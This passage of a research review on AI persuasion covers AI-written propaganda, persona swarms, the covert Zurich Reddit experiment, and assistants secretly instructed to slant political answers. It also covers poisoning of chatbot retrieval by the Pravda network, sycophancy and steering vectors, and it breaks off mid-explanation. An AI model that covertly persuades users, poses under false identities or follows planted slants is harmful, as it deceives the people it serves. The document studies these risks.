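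The retained share can also be a poor way to compare persuaders. A persuader who moves people by 4 points and keeps half of the effect ends up with 2 points, about the same as an AI that moves them by 12.9 and keeps 15%. A campaign cares about how many points remain on the day of the vote, which depends heavily on when it holds the conversation. If the one-month shares applied to an initial effect of 12.9 points, about 5 points would remain after a month, compared with the 1.9 that remained after five to ten months.

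## Automated propaganda

The second premise is that whoever controls a persuasive AI can copy its ability cheaply. Governments and firms that run influence operations are the most obvious customers for such copies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want.

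These operations used to need a large staff. Around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing posts for 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At its busiest, the team published almost 1,000 items a week, or about two and a half per person.

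Language models can do part of almost every job in a propaganda office. They can read a community's posts and estimate who its members are and what worries them. They can draft posts and articles, and translate them for operators who don't speak the audience's language. They can keep a fake person's biography and tone consistent for months and reply to strangers one at a time, which used to take too much labour to do at scale. They can also compare which posts drew a response and write more like those. The evidence of operators using AI for these tasks is strongest for drafting and translation. Systems that learn from responses without human help are still mostly a prediction.

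### AI-written articles against the originals

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first careful comparison of AI-written and real propaganda, which dates from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions of each. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

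| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from better English examples | 46.4% |
| The same, using only the best of three articles | 52.7% |

The last row overstates how persuasive the AI was, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic using the survey results, which a propagandist would not have, and some of the winners probably won by luck. In the other rows, a model that is now very old came within a few points of the originals with hardly any human effort. The effects are so large partly because the survey asked about the claims right after people read the article, and probably also because few people had heard the claims before.

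DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories word for word from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, changing little more than the name of the source. From 20 September, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could date the change because the operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes. In one article, they left a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

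After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its earlier, busier months. Wack and colleagues chose those months for comparison because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch. They could not rule out that something else had changed at the same time as the switch.

Lower costs cannot be the whole explanation, because copying and pasting is nearly free. The site published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, about 94 a day, and used no AI for most of that time. But it could only copy articles from outlets that already shared its slant. With AI, the operators could add the slant to an ordinary news report, or translate one from Russian.

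Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site began to cover a wider range of topics. They measured this by entropy, which is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as its topics multiply:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics. It does not show that the site as a whole became more varied, because a site with 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

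The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. The AI versions were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

DC Weekly's biggest success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. It was one of more than a dozen stories the operators had carefully invented. The thousands of rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper.

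Other propagandists have started using AI. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of machine-written text in collections of real-world disinformation rose after ChatGPT's release.

### What operators attempted and whom they reached

One of the most detailed inside views of the business comes from the internal papers of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers came to light in August 2025, and Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* presents an archive of them. (This is Brett Goldstein, who had no part in the GPT-3 experiment.) In public, GoLaxy offers to analyse public sentiment. In the documents, it claims it can reshape opinion for the Chinese government and target individual social media users, according to a New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Online Citizen's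 *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a system for watching Taiwanese politicians, tracking sentiment during elections and dividing Taiwanese society.

It is less clear how much of this GoLaxy has done. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the firm was already running subtle AI operations. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that the fake accounts researchers found in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns, and that fully autonomous systems were apparently still in testing. GoLaxy also has a commercial incentive to exaggerate what its product can do.

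Ohlberg describes GoLaxy as one of many competing firms that help Chinese officials monitor and steer online opinion. Most of these firms' systems still depend on human operators. At home, labour is plentiful, and the Communist Youth League alone can call on a network of 20 million part-time volunteers. But staff who write well in foreign languages are scarce, so AI should help these firms most when they target people abroad.

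AI should also help small operators more than large ones. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said that generative AI had cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence services. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* likewise predicts that AI will make the most difference to actors with few resources.

OpenAI's threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how two groups of accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans from many backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also used ChatGPT for office work, such as tidying lists of usernames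 and polishing reports to their superiors. The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked ChatGPT for short comments in bulk and for cartoons of President Trump.

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August was more elaborate. It promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, which ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. ChatGPT wrote social media posts and replies that led people to the institute's website, but contributed little to the website itself. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some named the wrong author, including one on migration that was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

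| Operation | What the operators attempted | Known audience |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 (before generative AI) | Fake American people and groups on several platforms | An estimated 126 million people on Facebook |
| DC Weekly, 2023 | A fake American news site to launder invented stories | Tens of thousands of people shared one story |
| Data Center Bandwagon, 2026 | Fake Americans who blamed data centres for high bills | Little or no visible engagement |
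| Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | Comments and cartoons against American trade and technology policy | Little or no visible engagement |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | A fake think tank, promoted by posts and Telegram channels | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel |

The Internet Research Agency's operation had by far the largest audience in the table and used no generative AI. Even with that audience, it may have had little influence. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

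OpenAI's reports are not a fair sample of propaganda operations, because OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models and catches only some of the operations that use them. OpenAI notes that China's official strategy for such work favours Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where no American company can monitor them. A well-hidden operation that reached millions might not appear in any report. OpenAI was also a target of the Chinese campaigns, so it isn't a neutral judge of their importance, although it says plainly that they failed to spread.

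In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such refusals may not stop a campaign, because operators rarely rely on a single tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) finds that they typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

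### Coordinated personas and false agreement

In most of these cases, human operators used AI to write quickly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes swarms of AI agents that could replace those operators. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One person could run thousands of them. Platforms often catch older networks because the accounts behave too much alike, but a swarm would be harder to catch because each account could have its own style and daily rhythm.

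*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, suggests that an operator could also make such personas look like members of a particular community by combining names, clothing, regional references and religious symbols. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario, not something that has already happened.

A swarm would mainly create the appearance of agreement, which persuades people differently from a good argument. If someone argues that a new tram line costs too much, a reader can check the figures no matter who supplied them. But agreement is evidence only if the people who agree reached their views independently.

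Suppose that ten residents write on a local forum that the tram will go over budget, and that each of them is right about such things 60% of the time. For a reader who started out undecided, each independent opinion multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Ten of them give

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or a 98% chance that the tram will go over budget

If one resident secretly wrote all ten comments, the reader should have stopped at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the writer was a lobbyist who would have said the same thing whatever the facts, the comments should not have changed the reader's estimate at all. Fact-checking is little help, because every figure in the comments could be correct, and a counterargument may not help much either. The reader needs to find out that one person wrote all the comments.

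Good evidence supports parts of this mechanism. Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how AI could strengthen the tactic by rewording the message each time. But repetition can make a claim seem truer even when everyone knows it comes from one source, so the effect is weak evidence about whether a false appearance of agreement persuades people.

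The argument about whole swarms is still largely theoretical. Schroeder and colleagues describe how swarms could harm democracy, but they call these "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. They expect AI to overcome the limits of human-run operations like the Internet Research Agency's, whose posts mostly reached a small group of users. That seems possible if personas can become accepted in communities and win followers there, but the 2026 operations in OpenAI's reports tried to build credible accounts and mostly failed to attract anyone.

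### The covert experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers ran the best-known test of AI personas on an unsuspecting public between November 2024 and March 2025. They used fake accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider.

For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies and another model chose the strongest. A researcher checked it for harmful content before it appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The generic kind used only the post. The personalised kind also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

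According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those modelled on successful comments 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. Personal data again added little, and imitating successful comments seems to have made the model less persuasive. The personalised replies also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

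The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks from these numbers. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because the rest had disappeared from the forum before the analysis. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, only 7.7%, though this count may include comments that the draft left out. People who post on r/ChangeMyView are also asking others to change their minds, and they can award a delta for anything from a complete reversal to one good point.

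The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The experiment did not vary these identities separately from the arguments, so nobody can tell how many deltas were due to each.

The experiment had ended before the protests began, although many accounts say the protests stopped it. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The moderators objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and had manipulated people without their consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers used a model to profile users and told it that those users had agreed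 to take part.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

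The draft says that no user suggested the comments were AI-generated. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public.

Moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. A language model labelled the tactics in each comment, and people checked samples of its labels. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience, in 43% of the comments. It cited outside sources in 75%, appealed to experience in 65%, and disagreed with the poster in 93%. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counterarguments contained no claim to authority.

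Some of these labels are very broad. Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46% of the comments "targeted" an identity, but one of their examples only mentions teenagers. A high rate of disagreement is expected because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. The analysis also doesn't link any tactic to deltas, so it doesn't show which of the AI's tactics worked.

The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, almost exactly one each, so the experiment tested single replies under false identities. It provides very little evidence on whether a crowd of fake accounts could persuade people by seeming to agree with one another.

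### The cost of a message and the cost of a changed mind

Making a message cheaper to produce does not make a changed mind cheaper by the same amount. Imagine an operation that pays $50 for an article and $950 to put it in front of 10,000 people, ten of whom change their minds. Each of the ten has cost $100. If AI writes an equally good article for $1, the cost falls to

($1 + $950) ÷ 10 = $95.10

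Although the article has become 50 times cheaper to produce, the cost of changing each mind has fallen by only about 5%. Estimates of the cost per persuaded voter show a similar but smaller gap.

AI would save much more if it also found the audience. On r/ChangeMyView the audience was already there, and posting a reply was free. Personas that joined existing conversations and gained followers could replace some of the $950 as well as the $50. The Zurich researchers did not show that this is cheap, because one of them read every comment before it was posted, and the forum they chose is unusual in welcoming arguments from strangers. Fake accounts would also be usable only for a limited time if platforms kept finding them.

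The Chinese and Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for captions, cartoons and short comments, which few people saw and almost nobody answered. The documented operations have not used the kind of one-to-one conversations in which AI outdid expert debaters. Some propagandists may already have stopped trying to persuade human readers. The pro-Russian Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors, apparently so that chatbots will absorb them.

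## Assistants that slant their answers

A slanted assistant is a general-purpose chatbot whose answers favour one side without disclosure. A propaganda site has to find readers, but anyone who can slant a popular chatbot's answers reaches its existing users, who came for help with an essay or a tax form and aren't expecting a political argument.

An assistant's owner might slant its answers deliberately, for example by instructing it to play down a scandal, but a slant can also arise without anyone choosing it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can be opinionated by accident, and that its opinions may differ between users and products. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes an imaginary developer that makes its assistant more soothing in political conversations. If earlier training had treated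 anger about policing as abusive more often than anger about taxes, the change would mute complaints about the police more than complaints about taxes, even though the developer only wanted a calmer tone.

Deliberately slanting an assistant's answers is manipulation, because users think the answers are impartial and whoever chose the slant knows they aren't. If the slant is accidental, nobody is trying to deceive users, but it can mislead just as many people and may take longer to find because no employee knows about it.

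### How a slant gets in

The quickest way to slant an assistant's answers is through the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message and users normally can't see. In a crude example from May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed the usual review but did not say who had made it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

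xAI then published Grok's prompts and promised tighter checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The February change was the subtler of the two, since users could hardly notice a source that was missing. In May, Grok also questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Even when a slant is obvious, outsiders may be unable to tell where it came from.

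A slant can also come from post-training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people or other models rate highly. If the raters share a political outlook, the model may learn it. A company could also reward a slant deliberately, and publishing the system prompt would not reveal it, because the slant would be trained into the model.

A model can also pick up a slant from the text used in its initial training. Jakesch and colleagues cite small audits in which the values in GPT-3's answers were closer to dominant American values than to those of other cultures. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI choosing it, since a model trained mostly on American text will tend to reproduce American assumptions.

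Many assistants search the web and summarise what they find, so people with no access to the company or its model can also slant answers by publishing pages that those assistants will retrieve. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about political "generative engine optimization", the practice of tailoring web content so that chatbots use it.

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to plant such sources, and researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. They also found that 8% of the answers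 referred to Kremlin-linked sites, and most of those answers warned that the source was unverified or disputed.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person who wanted help spreading them. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. A question about who started the war in Ukraine brings up thousands of sound reports, while a question about an invented scandal in a small town may bring up little except the network's articles. If they are right, most users would rarely see those articles, but someone who asked a chatbot to check a rumour they had heard elsewhere might well see them. Neither test measured whether people believed the answers.

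### Slanted help with writing and decisions

Jakesch and colleagues tested how a slanted assistant affects users by asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and GPT-3 had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to continue whatever argument the writer had already made.

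People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as the control group to praise it in their posts. In a later survey, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one moved them by 0.19 SD in the opposite direction, so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the result.

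Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the slant showed even in the posts of people who took four to six minutes to write five sentences. Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

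Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one, GPT-3.5 made suggestions that favoured standardised tests in schools. Participants' opinions moved towards the suggestions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and there was a shift even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less.

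If people were responding only to the information, the list should have worked about as well. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that writing with AI may also influence people by shifting them from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the ones it presents. Someone who would have begun with cyberbullying instead starts improving the AI's half-sentence about keeping in touch with grandparents. People may then infer their own opinion from what they have written, much as debaters can come to believe a side software assigned them.

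In the other experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. They told some participants before the task that the suggestions were biased, and told others right after it. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in opinion.

Chatbots can have a similar influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 made liberal, conservative or neutral by hidden instructions. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds between four services and asked the chatbot for feedback.

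In five of eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot, people's opinions on the obscure subjects shifted detectably towards the slant, sometimes against their own party. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot also changed their budgets, cutting education by an average of 5.7 percentage points between the first and final versions and raising veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

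The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative version focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one focused on equality and vulnerable residents.

About 54% of the people given a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. Recognising the slant may still help, because the groups were small and people who spot a slant may differ from those who don't. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT argued against the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans. It was less persuasive when people had read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. People may discount an AI more readily when it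 seems to favour their opponents than when it simply seems biased.

### Chatbots with no side to argue

Even Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved opinions. It made members of both parties more favourable to the two subjects that liberals usually support, multifamily housing and an old law called the Lacey Act, and the liberal version had no further effect. The shift in opinion alone doesn't show whether the neutral chatbot had a slant that nobody chose or people were responding to learning what an unfamiliar law does.

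Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to tell fair influence from slanted influence by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions competing experts. Pollsters record the citizens' opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. If chatbots shift opinions in the same directions as the polls do, their influence is less likely to be slanted.

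The experiment involved 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters of the participants discussed one group of proposals with a model that had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said afterwards that their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on general political questions and 1.30 on questions about how chatbots should behave. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some ordinary drift.

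Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same directions as in the earlier deliberative polls, but not among people who chatted about travel. The deliberative polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together, which the chatbots did not do. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. If they are right, even an assistant with no political leaning of its own may slant its answers towards the user's existing views.

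The six models had very similar effects. This is evidence against one company's assistant swaying its users differently from the rest, but a slant shared by all six would produce the same result. Users could not avoid a shared slant by switching between these assistants, or detect it by comparing what they say.

Assistants also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. When the models were not told to persuade, another model found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies. Of 372 human Reddit comments on the same topics, 63% contained one.

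These figures are less alarming than they sound. The list of techniques includes appeals to logic, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies, so almost any reply that gives a reason counts. The study also had no real users, so it couldn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5 relied unusually heavily on framing, the choice of which aspect of a subject to stress, while Claude Sonnet 4 used more evidence and the Chinese model Qwen3 used more appeals to positive emotion. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute such differences to training data and post-training. Two people who ask different models the same question may therefore get advice with a different emphasis, although neither company planned it.

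### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested what a slanted assistant can do when its users choose what to talk about, which the researchers had decided in all of the experiments above. They built an assistant with web search, voice conversations and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026, they invited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant and doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip. Their trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

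The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, while the other 1,738 used the normal version. At the end, 632 of those with the normal version had one overtly persuasive conversation about a basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

The assistant had a secret instruction to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation, when the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It had to leave the subject alone if no natural opening arose. Another model checked the additions, and if one in the final paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

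Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into many everyday conversations. About 1.8% of conversations on the platform were about economic problems and 4.5% were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
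|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| The same change on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (could be chance) | 21 |
| Increase in the feeling that the AI was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in the feeling that it was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert effect is probably real, but it is about a tenth the size of the overt one, partly because the arguments reached so few people. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned a basic income to only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned the policy to 60% of the group, in about 3.4% of their conversations.

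A mention was not always an argument. When the assistant was supposed to argue against a basic income, for example, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so this is the figure to use when estimating the effect on those reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 SD, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers. The calculation assumes that the secret instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument.

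Low reach is only part of the explanation. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers found. A passing remark persuades much less than a conversation does. In covert conversations, the sentences that named a basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one, and the user was usually trying to do something else.

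Secrecy does not seem to be the main obstacle to persuasion. In the petition experiments, the AI hid its goal and still won many signatures, because the whole conversation was about the cause. Velez and colleagues found something similar during the first four weeks on their own platform, when they paid participants to discuss social media. They secretly instructed the assistant either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

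| Experiment | How the subject came up | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant, Jakesch and colleagues | Researchers set the topic | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Covert defence of social media, Velez and colleagues | Researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.17 |
| Covert argument on a basic income, Velez and colleagues | Only when a conversation offered an opening | 0.034 |

Small influences might matter if they added up, but Velez and colleagues found no sign that they did. In seven surveys during the eight weeks, the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances to argue the assistant would get. The third of the covert group with the most predicted chances heard 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

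One possible reason is that the effect of each remark wore off before the next one came. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within seven days. This evidence is weak because the researchers thought of the comparison afterwards and people's own behaviour determined who was in each group.

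Participants also heard very few covert arguments. Even those with the most predicted openings averaged only 1.87 in eight weeks. The experiment shows that the effects of an argument every month or so do not build up, but it did not test daily arguments.

People in the covert group were still somewhat more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. Their trust in it did not fall detectably. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were paid $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, and some might have left without the payment. The survey answers are only a rough guide to how many users a company would lose, because it is easier to say you would rather not keep using an assistant than to switch.

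### What a less restrained company could do

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect, and that this would be easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off. The evidence supports this conclusion when the assistant has to bring up the subject itself, but less so when the user does. The writing and budget experiments suggest that when someone asks for help with a letter about social media or advice on a budget, a slanted answer can have a substantial effect without most people objecting.

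The assistant also had a fair number of chances to bring up a basic income. By one automated count, participants had about 18 conversations each that could have led to the subject, and the assistant mentioned it in only 11% of them. A bolder instruction would have made the assistant raise the subject more often and argue at greater length, but users would probably have liked it less. To estimate how much less, Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to users' actual messages and scored them with a model that predicts which answers people prefer. When the open replies raised a basic income, the original covert reply scored higher in 80% of the pairs. These scores only predict how real users would react.

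The slant came only from the system prompt, and persuasive post-training could make it stronger. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training increased the persuasive effect by at most 51%. That increase would raise the effect here from 0.034 SD to about 0.05 SD, which is still tiny. But they trained models to persuade people in conversations that were already about politics. Nobody has tested what would happen if a company trained its assistant to find openings for persuasion and use them without arousing suspicion.

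The basic income experiment did not use biased sources either. In the social media test, the hidden instruction also told the assistant to word its web searches to find evidence of benefits, and then to cite that evidence. Velez and colleagues did not test the searches separately, so how much they contributed is unknown. Users could find a slant in the sources harder to notice than a slant in the argument, because the assistant might accurately summarise a one-sided set of pages.

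Other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to hold conversations and steered the conversations towards economics, and they expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. A company could instead slant its assistant to the left or right on every topic, which would give it far more chances to persuade people but also leave far more slanted answers for an outside audit to find.

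How long the effects last is unknown. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they did not measure the overt effect again either. Participants also knew from the start that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary. They had used the assistant for only a month before the covert arguments began, mostly for practical tasks, so few are likely to have become emotionally attached to it.

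## Companions and sustained interaction

Unlike users of the assistant in the basic income experiment, people return to a companion chatbot for the conversation itself, and may tell it things they tell nobody else. Beth Barnes expected this kind of prolonged contact to influence people more than short encounters with strangers. Most research on companions, however, measures how attached people become to them, and people can be attached to someone without being persuaded by them.

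Companionship with AI is already common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use involved general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% involved companion products. Kirk and colleagues also cite a report that puts companion use among American teenagers as high as 70%. Even more people could drift into such a relationship, since *Tailored to you* reports that about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults in recent surveys use AI every day.

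### A trial that varied a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues later ran the most informative trial of how weeks of contact with a warm AI affect people. They needed to hold a chatbot's warmth at a precise level, which is hard to do with written instructions because users can persuade the model to abandon them. When simulated users asked models with such instructions to change their manner, for example to "act more like a tool", the models' warmth scores moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

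The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that software adds to them:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

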